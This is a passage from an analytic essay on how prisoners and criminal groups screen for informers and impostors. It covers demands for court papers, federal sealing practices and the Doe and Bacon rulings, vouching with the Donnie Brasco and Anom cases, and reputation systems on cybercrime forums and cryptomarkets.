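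On this account, a prisoner whose violence is already well known has less need to fight. Fights should then be most common where prisoners know least about one another, which need not be where the most violent people are. Women commit far less violence than men outside prison, but Gambetta cites research in which they fight at least as often as men inside. He argues that few women arrive with a reputation for violence, so they have more to prove. He also notes that younger prisoners fight more than older ones, who have had longer to become known.

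The evidence about age is weak support because young people also fight more outside prison. The comparison between women and men is better because it departs from the pattern outside prison, although staff in women's prisons may record scuffles that staff in men's prisons would ignore. A better test would be whether the same prisoners fight more after a transfer puts them among strangers.

If fights show prisoners how tough others are, prisoners should fight less when they can learn this in a less harmful way. *Games prisoners do not play* (Kaminski, 2022) describes prisons in which inmates put newcomers through initiation tests and use the results to assign them to different groups. The tests signal how tough each newcomer is, which Kaminski says discourages fighting. Experienced prisoners also settle disputes through verbal skill and informal adjudicators.

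These arrangements depend on prisoners hearing about one another. In *Prison Gangs, Norms, and Organizations*, the economist David Skarbek argues that inmates cannot rely on informal norms when the prison population is large and prisons are increasingly crowded. Organisations such as gangs then take over. They have defined memberships and explicit ways of passing on information and enforcing rules. Written records are useful to a gang that receives strangers from all over the country.

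### Checking the papers

Neither a fight nor an initiation test shows whether a newcomer has informed on anyone. In many federal prisons, inmates therefore ask a new arrival for "his papers", meaning documents from his case. If he has none, they tell him to get them, which may mean asking relatives or writing to the court. Judge Morgan Christen (2017), in *United States v. Doe*, cites a committee of judges that reported that inmates routinely make this demand and punish newcomers who refuse.

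The demand is a form of screening. A prisoner who did not cooperate loses almost nothing by showing his file, while one who did risks a beating or worse. Refusing to show the file is therefore suspicious. The file is also more believable than the newcomer's own account, because judges and lawyers wrote it for their own purposes and he had little control over its contents.

According to Hornby, the Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, reported in 2001 that inmates were pressuring others for two documents that could identify informers: the presentence report, which a probation officer prepares for the judge, and the judge's written statement of reasons. To prevent this, the courts stopped publishing the statements of reasons, and in 2002 the Bureau forbade prisoners to keep either document in their cells.

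The rest of the court file stayed public, but when it existed only on paper, people had to visit the courthouse to read it. In 2003 and 2004 the federal judiciary approved putting criminal files on the internet. By 2006 a website called Who's A Rat was using documents downloaded from the courts' system to name cooperators and undercover agents.

### How often did the checks lead to harm?

The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, surveyed federal judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation offices about harm to cooperators over the previous three years (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada, 2016, *Survey of Harm to Cooperators*). Respondents reported at least 571 instances of harm or threats to defendants and witnesses, including 31 murders of defendants who had cooperated, according to the committee report that Christen cites. Defendants were most at risk in custody.

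Most of the reports concerned threats. In Williams's breakdown for the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules, judges reported 339 threats of physical harm to defendants or witnesses, 221 threats to friends or family, and 133 cases of physical harm or murder. One incident could involve several of these harms or threats. Plea agreements identified cooperators most often, with 134 reports, followed by 5K1.1 motions with 110 and sentencing memoranda with 71.

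Courts were also receiving more requests from prisoners for their own case papers, according to committee minutes from April 2017 that Hornby quotes. Some of these prisoners presumably had not cooperated and wanted to prove it. Others may have cooperated but asked anyway because fellow prisoners had ordered them to.

The survey relied on respondents' memories of a three-year period. Two respondents could report the same incident, which would make the total too high. But the total could also be too low, because the questionnaire capped the highest answers and judges never hear of some threats. Respondents also had to decide whether a court document had exposed the victim, when a co-defendant might have done so.

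The Department of Justice counted 20,819 defendants who received reductions for cooperation between 2013 and 2015. That count includes everyone rewarded after sentencing but only some of those rewarded at sentencing. Thirty-one murders would be about one for every 670 of these defendants. This estimate is rough because the murder and defendant counts cover slightly different periods. The real risk of murder was probably lower, since the defendant count leaves out many cooperators, unless judges missed a good number of killings.

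The districts with the fewest cooperators reported about 6.7 instances of harm or threat for every 100 reductions, compared with 2.1 in those with the most. Williams was not surprised, because the survey also covered people whom others only suspected of cooperating. The cap on answers would also explain some of the difference if it lowered the counts mainly in busy courts.

### How a sealed document gives a cooperator away

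A court can seal a document so that only the judge and the parties can read it. For a long time courts mostly did this on request, and the requests often came from cooperators. The docket, the public list of everything filed in a case, still showed a sealed entry or skipped a number. Williams and colleagues found that inmates treated either sign as enough to identify a cooperator, even without reading the document.

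This could also endanger people who had not cooperated, since courts seal documents for other reasons too. Suppose that 108 of 1,000 prisoners cooperated, which matches the national rate for 2017. Suppose also that courts sealed something in all 108 of their cases, and in 22 others for reasons such as protecting medical details. Of the 130 prisoners with a sealed entry, 83% would be cooperators. If inmates attacked all 130, about one victim in six would be someone who had not cooperated.

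When the Department of Justice asked 14 local federal prosecutors' offices about their practices, they recognised that sealing only the cooperators' documents let others work out who was cooperating. One district had largely stopped sealing cooperators' plea agreements and instead described the cooperation in an unfiled attachment. Another put the same broad language about cooperation into every plea agreement, so readers could not tell from it whether a particular defendant was cooperating.

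### A sealed supplement in every case

In June 2016 the judiciary's Committee on Court Administration and Case Management recommended a similar approach for the whole country, until the judiciary could consider a permanent rule. Every plea agreement and sentencing memorandum would have a public part and a sealed supplement that either described the defendant's cooperation or stated that there had been none. Every plea and sentencing hearing would include a private conference at the judge's bench, and the court would seal that part of the transcript. Anyone who requested a docket would receive a letter explaining that all cases contained sealed supplements.

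The committee's recommendation was meant to make cooperators' dockets look like everyone else's, which is a form of pooling. The letter matters because pooling protects a cooperator only if the people reading his docket know that everybody has a sealed entry. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 prisoners in the earlier example if only some courts follow the recommendation.

| Courts' practice | Prisoners with a sealed entry | Cooperators among them | Cooperators among the rest |
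|---|---|---|---|
| Seal only in particular cases | 130 | 83% | 0% |
| Half the prisoners come from courts that seal in every case | 565 | 19% | 0% |
| Seal in every case | 1,000 | 10.8% | No such prisoners |

Even partial adoption helps cooperators a great deal in this example, if inmates know about the new practice and cannot tell which courts follow it. But it hurts people who did not cooperate. Most of them had clean files that cleared them completely, and now they have sealed entries that leave them under some suspicion. Inmates who haven't heard of the new practice will go on treating a sealed entry as strong evidence of cooperation, and may attack a man who never spoke to a prosecutor.

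Pooling also cannot bring suspicion below the proportion of defendants who really cooperated. Hornby reports that prosecutors sought reductions for cooperation in 34.8% of cases in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which includes Philadelphia, but only 3.1% in the Eastern District of Virginia. Inmates who know those rates could still suspect a man from Philadelphia much more than a man from Virginia, even if both courts sealed a supplement in every case.

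Some evidence suggests that uniform practices help. Williams told the rules committee that courts which took protective steps generally had lower rates of harm than expected, except that harm was more frequent than expected in courts that only sealed documents at the parties' request. This fits the theory well, but courts chose their own practices and may have differed in other ways. Among the 14 prosecutors' offices, those with explicit and uniform practices were the most satisfied. Only one of them, in the Northern District of Texas, worked in a district that filed a sealed supplement in every case.

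Some courts adopted the recommendation. Since 1 February 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri has required prosecutors to file a sealed statement whenever a defendant pleads guilty, and it holds a bench conference at every plea and sentencing hearing. The judge reads the same announcement before each conference, so that neither the conference nor the announcement reveals whether the defendant cooperated.

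### United States v. Doe

The recommendation soon came before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A man the court called John Doe had pleaded guilty to importing methamphetamine and then told the government about members of an international drug cartel. One of them had already warned him, "Don't play us dirty because we know where your family is." Prosecutors asked for a lower sentence, and the titles of their filings on the public docket mentioned 5K1.1. Anyone who knew the term could tell from the titles alone that he had cooperated.

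Doe asked the trial judge to seal the filings and change the docket. The judge refused, partly because no one had identified a specific threat and partly because the sentencing hearing would reveal the cooperation anyway. Doe answered that prisoners distinguish between a rumour that someone cooperated and written proof from a court. The distinction makes sense because an inmate can easily invent a rumour about an enemy but would struggle to put a false entry on a court's docket. Christen agreed that a document anyone could find online was more dangerous than words spoken in a courtroom.

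The appeals court ordered the trial judge to seal the documents and remove the references. Christen considered blacking out the revealing passages instead, but concluded that this would set Doe's case apart from those of people who had not cooperated. Two months later the Ninth Circuit (2017) relied on *Doe* when it ordered another trial court to seal a sentencing memorandum and hearing transcripts.

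*Doe* did not settle whether courts could seal a supplement in every case. Christen wrote that such supplements would keep cooperation from being immediately apparent, and that courts could adopt some version of the recommendation. But judges still had to decide each request to seal individually. This makes pooling difficult, because if judges seal only the files of defendants in danger, a sealed file again suggests that the defendant cooperated.

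### A prisoner who wanted his file open

Utah's federal court filed a sealed supplement with every plea agreement, whether or not the defendant had cooperated with the government. Michael Bacon, who pleaded guilty there to robbing two banks and a credit union, had not cooperated, and his supplement said only that he had no cooperation agreement. He refused to sign it because he expected other prisoners to see that his file contained a sealed document and conclude that he had informed. The trial judge kept it sealed to protect "the rare person who does cooperate".

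Bacon's fear was reasonable because many other districts did not require sealed supplements. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) pointed out that Utah has no federal prison, so its convicts serve their time in other states among people whose courts had no such rule. Bacon was in the table's middle row only if the other inmates understood Utah's practice. If they did not, they could treat him as a first-row case.

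In *United States v. Bacon*, Judge Briscoe (2020), writing for the appeals court that covers Utah, sent the case back. The trial judge should have presumed that court records are public, made the government justify the secrecy, and given reasons specific to Bacon's case instead of relying on a local rule that applied to everyone. Briscoe noted that another appeals court had rejected a blanket sealing policy in 2016.

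The ruling exposes a weakness of this kind of pooling. Cooperators benefit when everyone has a sealed supplement, but prisoners who did not cooperate would rather show that theirs is harmless. If Bacon can get his opened, the next prisoner who did not cooperate has a reason to ask for the same, and other inmates can demand that he ask. Before long, most of the supplements that remain sealed belong to cooperators. Economists call this unravelling, and a court can prevent it only by refusing to open the supplements even of prisoners who did not cooperate.

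Six months after the ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah struck out the local rule and ended the sealed supplements in every case in *General Order No. 20-024* (2020).

### The objection from open justice

By then the judiciary had declined to make the recommendation a national rule. Judge Donald Molloy (2017) records in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* that every member of the committee considered the threat to cooperators serious, but none spoke in favour of the proposed rules. Members strongly opposed holding a private bench conference in every case, and some objected to replacing a culture of transparency with one of secrecy. Some also doubted that the Federal Judicial Center's survey was strong enough evidence for such a large change. Many wanted to try changes in the prisons and the electronic filing system first.

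Hornby opposes disguising cooperation for a similar reason. Congress requires judges to state their reasons for a sentence in open court. If judges hide the effect of cooperation, victims cannot know why an offender received a short sentence, and defence lawyers cannot cite earlier cases to argue that their own clients deserve the same. The public also has reason to doubt the explanations in every other case, since any might be incomplete. Pooling keeps the information from all these people as well as from the inmates who would misuse it.

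Hornby also doubts that secrecy would work, because co-defendants and their families may know who cooperated, and some cooperators testify in public. He would allow courts to seal the details of cooperation for a limited time when there is a strong reason, but wants judges to say openly whether cooperation affected the sentence. He thinks protecting prisoners is the Bureau of Prisons' job.

A task force of judges and officials proposed making the files harder to get. Courts would send certain documents only to the prison warden, who would let the inmate read them in a secure area. The Bureau would punish inmates who forced others to show their papers. The public would generally have to visit the courthouse to see plea and sentencing documents, while lawyers could still read them online. These measures would restore some of the inconvenience of paper files without requiring every case to look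 the same. They might also give a newcomer an excuse for having no papers, because nobody else on his wing would have any.

In 2019 Hornby described how practices varied across the federal courts, sometimes even between judges in the same district, and Utah's order the following year added to the variation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri kept its sealed statements and bench conferences. A man sentenced in St Louis and a man sentenced in Salt Lake City can therefore end up in the same prison, where only the first has a sealed entry to explain.

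## How does vouching work, and how is it defeated?

Vouching means staking one's own standing or safety on the trustworthiness of a person one introduces. The voucher loses that stake if the newcomer proves untrustworthy. He may also be able to describe parts of the newcomer's past that court papers don't cover, either because the newcomer has no convictions or because the events happened after his last case ended.

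A person who vouches for a newcomer can speak only for the time they have known each other. Someone who grew up with the newcomer can account for most of his life, but someone who met him two years ago knows only how he has behaved since, and a state agent can keep up an act for that long. An old friend's knowledge can also go out of date, because the police may have recruited the newcomer as an informer last month.

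### What the voucher stands to lose

A stake gives the voucher a reason to be honest and to check before he speaks. It matters more when he also gains from the introduction, because he then has a reason to recommend people he doubts. Suppose a smuggler earns a fee for each driver he introduces, and his partners will punish him if the driver turns out to be an impostor. He gains by vouching when

fee > chance that the driver is an impostor × punishment.

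If an introducer earns a fee of 10 and faces a punishment worth 200 for vouching for an impostor, he vouches only for drivers whose chance of being one he puts below 5%. If the fee rises to 40, he accepts a risk of up to 20%, and his partners would have to raise the punishment to 800 to restore the old limit. With no punishment, he would introduce anybody. An acquaintance who earns nothing from the introduction doesn't have this reason to vouch for a doubtful driver, so his word is some evidence even if he would lose nothing by being wrong.

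Like the punishment for using a false badge, the punishment for vouching for an impostor works only if the group can catch the offender, so it must be able to trace the impostor back to whoever introduced him.

Heavy punishment also has drawbacks. An acquaintance who gains nothing by vouching will probably keep quiet if a mistake could get him killed, so the group loses some of its most honest references. A voucher who begins to suspect his own recruit also has a reason to hide it, since he is certain to lose 200 if he admits the mistake but might lose nothing if the others never find out. The group could pardon vouchers who report their own mistakes, but careless vouchers would then have less to fear.

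The penalty for vouching for an impostor, however severe, won't deter someone whom the impostor has completely convinced, because he sees no risk of being wrong.

### Errors in a chain of introductions

In online markets, ratings from strangers partly replace introductions. Elsewhere, a criminal may reach a new partner through several people, each of whom knows only the next. If each introduction has a 5% chance of error, independent of the others, a chain of five has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of containing at least one error.

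| Chance of error in each introduction | One introduction | Three in a row | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

The risk over five introductions stays within 5% only if each person who vouches is wrong no more than about once in a hundred times, and few people know their acquaintances well enough to be that accurate.

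A group can lower the risk by requiring two people to vouch for each newcomer. If they judge him separately and each is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one such mistake over five introductions falls to about 1.2%. But if the second person met the newcomer through the first and took his word, the chance is still 23%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an impostor who gets in can vouch for other impostors, which makes further errors more likely. The position of an error also matters. Suppose an impostor at the very start brings in three people, each of them brings in three more, and so on for four rounds. He would then have 120 people below him, and his position could endanger all of them even if they were all real criminals whom their vouchers had judged correctly.

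### How offenders find one another

The best recent evidence on whether criminals rely on earlier dealings and shared contacts comes from the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria in southern Italy. *The dynamics of criminal collaboration* (Calderoni, Lerner and Bright, 2025) uses court documents from three investigations, Crimine, Infinito and Minotauro, which ran between 2006 and 2011. The documents record about 1,560 meetings and 2,500 phone calls among some 2,250 people. For each meeting or call, the researchers compared the group that took part to at least a thousand other groups that could have.

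People who had already met were more likely to meet again. A one-standard-deviation increase in past joint meetings raised the rate of future ones by 23% to 85%, depending on the investigation and the model. The same increase in past phone calls raised the rate of future calls by 10% to 40%. Past meetings also predicted later calls, but past calls raised the rate of later meetings by only 3% to 7%, so talking on the phone was apparently a poor substitute for meeting. The models control for kinship, clan and leadership, but two men may still have kept meeting because their work required it, whether or not their trust grew.

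Two members who had each met the same third person were less likely to meet each other, the opposite of what we would expect if members found partners mainly through introductions. In the fullest model, a typical increase in shared contacts cut the rate of joint meetings by 56% in Minotauro, 46% in Infinito and 15% in Crimine. For phone calls, the estimated effect was slightly positive, but it was statistically clear only in Crimine.

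Calderoni and colleagues suggest that the 'Ndrangheta restricted its meetings to control access to information and decisions. A go-between may also have his own reason to keep his contacts apart, since they need him only until they can deal with each other directly. In the Infinito investigation, leaders brought their contacts together more than other members did, which fits the idea that the people with the most standing make the introductions. The other two investigations showed no clear difference.

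Earlier studies may have exaggerated the role of shared contacts because researchers often count a meeting as a link between every pair of people who attended. A meeting of ten then produces 45 pairs and 120 triangles, or groups of three who all appear to know each other, even if nobody introduced anyone. The largest meeting in these files had 79 participants and would have produced almost 80,000 triangles.

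The study by Calderoni and colleagues provides little evidence on how a stranger gets in, because it covers only the contacts inside an existing organisation that investigators chose to record. They cite earlier research in which friendship, work and kinship drew people into organised crime. They also argue that people with overlapping ties have more to lose by betraying each other. The same should hold for vouching, since a man who recommends someone to a person who is both his neighbour and his business partner risks more than one deal if he is wrong.

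### Donnie Brasco

In September 1976 the FBI agent Joseph Pistone began infiltrating the New York Mafia by posing as a jewel thief called Donnie Brasco. By the summer of 1981, according to American Mafia History, he was a trusted associate of the Bonanno family and close to full membership.

Anthony Mirra brought the agent known as Donnie Brasco to the Bonanno family, according to Den of Geek's *How the Real Donnie Brasco Bought a Mob Family a Reprieve*. Benjamin Ruggiero, a soldier (the lowest rank of full member) in captain Dominick Napolitano's crew, then mentored him. Crime Library's *The Bonanno Family* records that the family even proposed the agent for membership.

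These men had years to observe Brasco, but only after the deception had begun. Their opinions weren't independent either, because the same performance had convinced all of them and each could see that the others trusted him. Endorsements from three such men are much weaker evidence than the chain example would suggest.

Pistone knew that vouching for Brasco had put Ruggiero in danger, according to All That's Interesting's *The True Story Behind ‘Donnie Brasco’ And The Real FBI Operation*. The FBI withdrew Pistone in the summer of 1981 and told Napolitano two days later that Brasco was an FBI agent, according to Crime+Investigation's *Donnie Brasco*. The Mafia offered $500,000 for Pistone's death.

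On 17 August the mob sent for Napolitano. He gave a bartender his jewellery and apartment keys and asked him to look after his pigeons, so he probably expected to be killed. Den of Geek cites later testimony that two men shot Napolitano in a basement on Staten Island. Ruggiero refused to believe that Brasco was an agent. The authorities arrested Ruggiero within days of his hearing the news, which may have saved his life.

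The mob also killed Mirra, but Den of Geek mentions a power struggle inside the family, so his death may not have been only a punishment for the introduction. It is also unclear whether the family lost its seat on the Commission, the Mafia's governing board, because of the exposure. The Mob Museum's *Joe Pistone* mentions that New York's other crime families suspended the Bonannos, but Crime Library attributes the loss to the family's disorder and places it earlier.

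Even on a cautious reading, a man who vouched for the wrong person could be killed, and Mafia members presumably knew this. The threat did not protect the family, because the men who vouched for Brasco trusted him. It may even have helped the FBI afterwards, since a man who expects his friends to kill him has a strong reason to accept police protection. Napolitano, however, still went to his last meeting.

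### Anom

The FBI used vouching on a much larger scale when it secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom. An FBI agent described the operation under oath in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Cheviron, 2021).

For years, drug traffickers paid for phones that could do little except send encrypted messages to other phones of the same brand. One supplier, Phantom Secure, charged $1,500 to $2,000 for six months of service. Buyers could get its phones only through a distributor they knew, not in a shop or online. The distributor often vetted them through a personal relationship or their criminal reputation.

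Phantom Secure closed after US authorities arrested its chief executive in March 2018. The FBI then recruited an informant who had distributed phones for Phantom Secure and a rival, Sky Global, and had invested in a new phone, Anom. The informant was facing charges and offered Anom to the FBI in the hope of a shorter sentence. The FBI also paid the informant $120,000, plus about $60,000 in expenses. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police built a master key into Anom's system that let them store and read every message.

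In October 2018 the informant began offering the phones to three former Phantom distributors, who were mainly connected to criminals in Australia. Their knowledge of the informant was presumably accurate, since the informant had supplied traffickers and had a conviction for importing drugs, but it was out of date because they did not know about the deal with the FBI. Cheviron writes that they agreed "seeing a huge payday".

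| Time | Spread of Anom |
|---|---|
| Trial from October 2018 | About 50 phones |
| October 2019 | Several hundred users, mostly in Australia |
| Just before 12 March 2021 | About 3,000 active users |
| May 2021 | Close to 9,000 active users, out of 11,800 phones in over 90 countries |

Growth was slow at first and depended on word of mouth, but it accelerated when the authorities shut down competing services. Demand rose after European investigators announced their operation against EncroChat in July 2020. Active users tripled in about two months after US charges closed Sky Global in March 2021. Traffickers who had just lost their phones needed new ones quickly, so they had less time to ask questions.

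The FBI ended the operation in June 2021. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, lists more than 12,000 devices in over 100 countries, more than 300 criminal syndicates, 27 million messages and 800 arrests. Arrests had reached about 1,200 by February 2025, according to the same office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. That is roughly one arrest for every ten phones, so many users whose messages the police could read were apparently never arrested.

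### Distributors who trusted their own product

The distributors vetted buyers to keep the police from getting a phone, but this was the wrong check because the police already controlled the phones.

Many distributors were clearly sincere. Alexander Dmitrienko, who sold Anom from Spain, used it to offer cocaine. Aurangzeb Ayub, who had been in prison in Dubai for selling encrypted phones, recommended Anom from his own experience and contrasted it with EncroChat and Sky. A seller who discusses his own drug deals on the phone he is selling could hardly have a larger stake in its security. But this proves only that he trusts the phone, because he has no better way than his customers of knowing who else can read the messages.

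The evidence that users could see was also misleading. Distributors could remotely erase a phone that police had seized, and they promoted this as a security feature. The erasure worked, but the authorities had already copied the messages. Lost shipments didn't clearly point to the phones either. In October 2020, Belgian police found about 613 kilograms of cocaine among cans of tuna after the FBI had read the traffickers' messages, but the owners could have blamed an informer or a lucky customs officer.

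Some users limited the damage by dividing their business between brands, so that one compromised phone revealed only part of a deal. Cheviron saw groups arrange shipments on Anom and handle the money on Sky or another service, Ciphr.

Genuine criminals introduced Pistone, an undercover FBI agent, to their superiors, and they recommended Anom, a phone the FBI secretly monitored, to one another. After the first deception, each new introduction spread the error, even when the person making it was honest and careful. Harsher punishment would not have helped, because the people who vouched later had no doubts to act on. A group can catch this kind of error only through a check that doesn't rely on those introductions, such as having an independent engineer examine the phone's software and servers.

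### The court rulings on Anom

Defendants in several countries asked courts to exclude the messages. In the United States, eight distributors extradited from other countries did so. The district court refused, concluding that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not apply to them. All eight then pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy.

In Australia, police charged about 400 people. Two of them argued that the police had unlawfully intercepted their messages, and lost in the South Australian courts. The High Court agreed to hear their appeal in November 2024. Two weeks later, the government introduced a bill declaring that information collected under the warrants had been obtained lawfully and not intercepted, and Parliament passed it within days (Balani, 2026, *AN0M in the High Court*). The High Court unanimously upheld the new law in *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia*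 (2025). That made the original appeal pointless, so the court never decided whether the operation had been lawful without the new law. Trial judges can still exclude messages on other grounds, such as relevance.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) held in January 2025 that prosecutors could use the Anom messages. According to a press release quoted by the detectives' association BDK, the phones' high price and the restriction of sales to criminal circles made buying one suspicious in itself. The exclusive sales network that had reassured criminals about the phones also gave the court a reason to suspect anyone who owned one, much as a gang tattoo can identify its wearer to the police.

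The German defendants also objected that nobody would tell them which European country had hosted the server or show them the court order that allowed the copying. The BGH answered that German courts should presume that foreign authorities act lawfully unless there are reliable signs otherwise. In *2 BvR 625/25* (2025), the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) saw no constitutional objection either. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance* criticises both decisions for leaving defendants with no country where they could effectively challenge how the FBI obtained the evidence.

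Six days after the constitutional ruling, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published an investigation that casts doubt on the presumption. According to *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* ("trust instead of the rule of law"; Althaus and Samek, 2025), the newspaper had seen the secret order that a court in Vilnius, Lithuania, issued on 3 October 2019, as well as correspondence between FBI agents and Lithuanian police. It concluded that the authorities had systematically deceived the court. If so, the German judges trusted the order much as buyers trusted a distributor, without knowing that the court that issued it had been deceived.

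The BGH has continued to admit the messages. In a February 2026 ruling (Omnilex, 2026), it overturned the acquittals of three men on some drug charges. A lower court had acquitted them on those charges because the Anom chats were the only possible evidence.

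## How do criminals screen partners they never meet?

Anom spread by word of mouth, so a buyer usually knew somebody who already used the phone. People who buy drugs, stolen card numbers or hacking tools online often know only the seller's username. They cannot ask his neighbours or old cellmates about him, and if he cheats them they cannot find him. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus (2012), in *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, points out that cybercriminals collaborate widely, even though we might expect these problems to make them work alone.

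Over seven years, Lusthaus interviewed almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former cybercriminals. He explains in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* that cybercriminals prefer partners they have dealt with before. When they need a new one, they ask people they know or read published reviews. For large deals they may use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives what he ordered. A senior forum member can also hear disputes and sometimes ban the loser.

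The table sets the main substitutes for personal acquaintance against the four things a criminal cannot see in a partner.

| Substitute | Is he a state agent? | Will he cheat? | Is he competent? | Will he talk later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived username | Little help, since police can take over an account | Helps if the name is worth more than the theft | Some help | Some help, since a partner who knows only a username has less to tell |
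| Buyer ratings | No help | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Entry deposit | Little help, since police can pay it | Helps up to the size of the deposit | Little help | No help |
| Escrow | No help | Helps, one deal at a time | Some help, if the buyer can refuse bad goods | No help |
| Vouch from a member | Some help | Some help | Some help | Little help |
| List of known cheats | No help | Helps until the cheat changes his name | Little help | No help |

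Anonymity protects drug sellers more than buyers. A buyer has to give the seller a postal address, while the seller gives only a username.

### Open channels and the ripper tax

In the 2000s, criminals traded stolen card numbers on open chat channels that anybody could join by choosing a username. Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio asked in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) why anyone would sell a card number there for as little as 50 cents when the account behind it might hold thousands of dollars. Part of their answer was that many sellers were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing.

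The economist George Akerlof's theory of the market for lemons explains how hidden quality can stop trade altogether. Suppose the quality q of the goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q, so both could gain from every sale if buyers could see q. Since buyers can't, all the goods sell at one price p. Only sellers with q below p will offer their goods, so the average quality on offer is p/2 and buyers will pay at most 0.75p. That is below p at every price, so nobody trades.

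Some trade can survive if buyers factor in the risk of being cheated, which is why Herley and Florêncio compare rippers, or dishonest sellers, to a tax. They assume that a working card number is worth $35 to a thief, because the average fraud is $350 and banks stop 90% of it. If a number sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, only one number in five can be real. For every 1,000 numbers sold, honest sellers would collect $700 and rippers $2,800.

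The 80% figure depends heavily on how much fraud banks are assumed to stop. If banks stopped 95% of it, a working number would be worth $17.50 and the proportion of rippers would be 60%. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale, so there was no direct count of how often buyers lost their money.

Other signs of cheating were easier to observe. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers that people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine number passes. The channel also offered commands for testing whether a card was valid, but they did not work as advertised and may have been a way for the administrator to steal the numbers that users typed in.

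Some channels kept lists of rippers, but a ripper could choose a new nickname and start again. The lists could also harm honest sellers, because rippers profited from driving them out with false accusations, which were hard to tell from true ones.

Herley and Florêncio concluded that the underground economy had two tiers. Criminals who found reliable partners would keep dealing with them to avoid the ripper tax, leaving the open channels to newcomers, cheats and people selling goods they could not turn into money themselves. Yip, Webber and Shadbolt, in *Trust among Cybercriminals* (2013), gave a much more favorable account of the forums where criminals trade card data, and compared them to high finance. The two accounts are compatible because forums can keep a record of each member's dealings, which open chat channels mostly cannot do.

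### Making a username worth keeping

A username protects buyers only if its owner would lose something by dropping it. Suppose an established seller earns 10 a week, while a newcomer earns 4 a week for his first ten weeks because buyers don't trust him yet. An established seller who steals his customers' money and returns under a new name loses 6 a week for ten weeks, or 60 in all. He will steal if he can take more than 60. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as established sellers, a seller would lose nothing by changing names, so distrust of newcomers helps keep established sellers honest.

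Many people who sell drugs online use cryptomarkets, sites on the dark web that resemble eBay and hide users' identities and locations. New sellers offer free samples and price-match guarantees, according to Nautilus, which fits the idea that they have to spend money to build a reputation. Nicolas Christin (2013) tracked an early cryptomarket, Silk Road, for eight months. Most sellers disappeared within about three months of arriving, but 112 stayed for the whole period. Some of those who disappeared may have been cheats who changed their names, and others may have sold too little.

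A name is also worth less if the market is about to close. With three weeks left, the seller in the example would lose at most 18 by cheating. Cryptomarkets rarely last more than a year, according to *Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020). A seller therefore has more reason to behave well if buyers on the next market will recognise him and believe his old ratings.

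### What good ratings earn

Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, used transaction records from a cryptomarket to test whether buyers' ratings affected drug sellers' later business. Sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. This gave sellers a financial reason to behave well, even though the traders were anonymous and no court could enforce a sale.

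Later studies disagree about the price premium. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of research on online markets which found that good ratings raised prices overall, but had no effect or lowered them in about 41% of the studies. Holtkamp and colleagues suspected that ratings matter more for some goods than others, so they examined 10,465 exchanges among 4,891 traders on Silk Road 3.1, a later market. Ratings and the tone of written reviews affected prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription ones. Buyers of prescription pills can look for the manufacturer's markings in a photograph, while heroin buyers have to rely on what others say about the product.

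Researchers found little evidence that ratings mattered more for drugs with heavier criminal penalties. This makes sense if buyers use ratings to judge the product and the seller's honesty. Ratings would not help buyers identify an undercover officer who sends good drugs on time, because that officer would also get excellent reviews.

Ratings can also be too generous to be much use. Nautilus reports that 97.8% of 184,804 reviews on Silk Road were positive and only 1.4% negative. Perhaps nearly all the sales went well, but sellers can also praise themselves from false accounts, as *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (2023) points out. The system also depends on buyers writing reviews. *The Moral Embeddedness of Cryptomarkets* asks why they do, since a buyer who will probably never deal with the seller again gains nothing from warning the next customer.

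A good record can even make a final theft more profitable. A seller with thousands of positive reviews can collect payment for many orders before the first complaints appear.

### The villain's dilemma in the laboratory

Researchers cannot easily tell from market data whether publishing people's records makes them behave better, because sellers with good ratings may have been more honest from the start. Andrighetto and colleagues tested this with 378 students at LUISS University in Rome. Each student first rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning more for higher numbers. This let the researchers measure how dishonest people were when acting alone.

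The students then played 30 rounds of the villain's dilemma in fixed groups of six. In each round a student could stay out and earn 2 units, or enter and try to find a partner. In each pair, one student rolled a die in private and reported a number. The other saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too.

- If the numbers matched, each partner earned that number of units.
- If the second number was exactly one lower, the second player took the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing.
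- Any other combination paid neither of them anything.

If the first player reported 6, the second could report 6 and earn 6, or report 5 and earn 11. Two honest players would earn an average of only 1.07 units each, so entering made sense only if both partners lied about their dice. Two purely selfish players would do about as badly. The second would always undercut the first, so the first would report 1, which can't be undercut, and each would earn 1.

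The researchers varied what the students knew about one another. In the public version, everyone saw the previous reports of all group members who had played, with each member identified by a shape such as a star. In the two private versions, a student saw only the current partner's previous report, and only one of these versions also showed the partner's shape.

| Result | Public history | Private history, partner identified | Private history, partner not identified |
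|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 126 | 132 | 120 |
| Decisions to enter | 93.7% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
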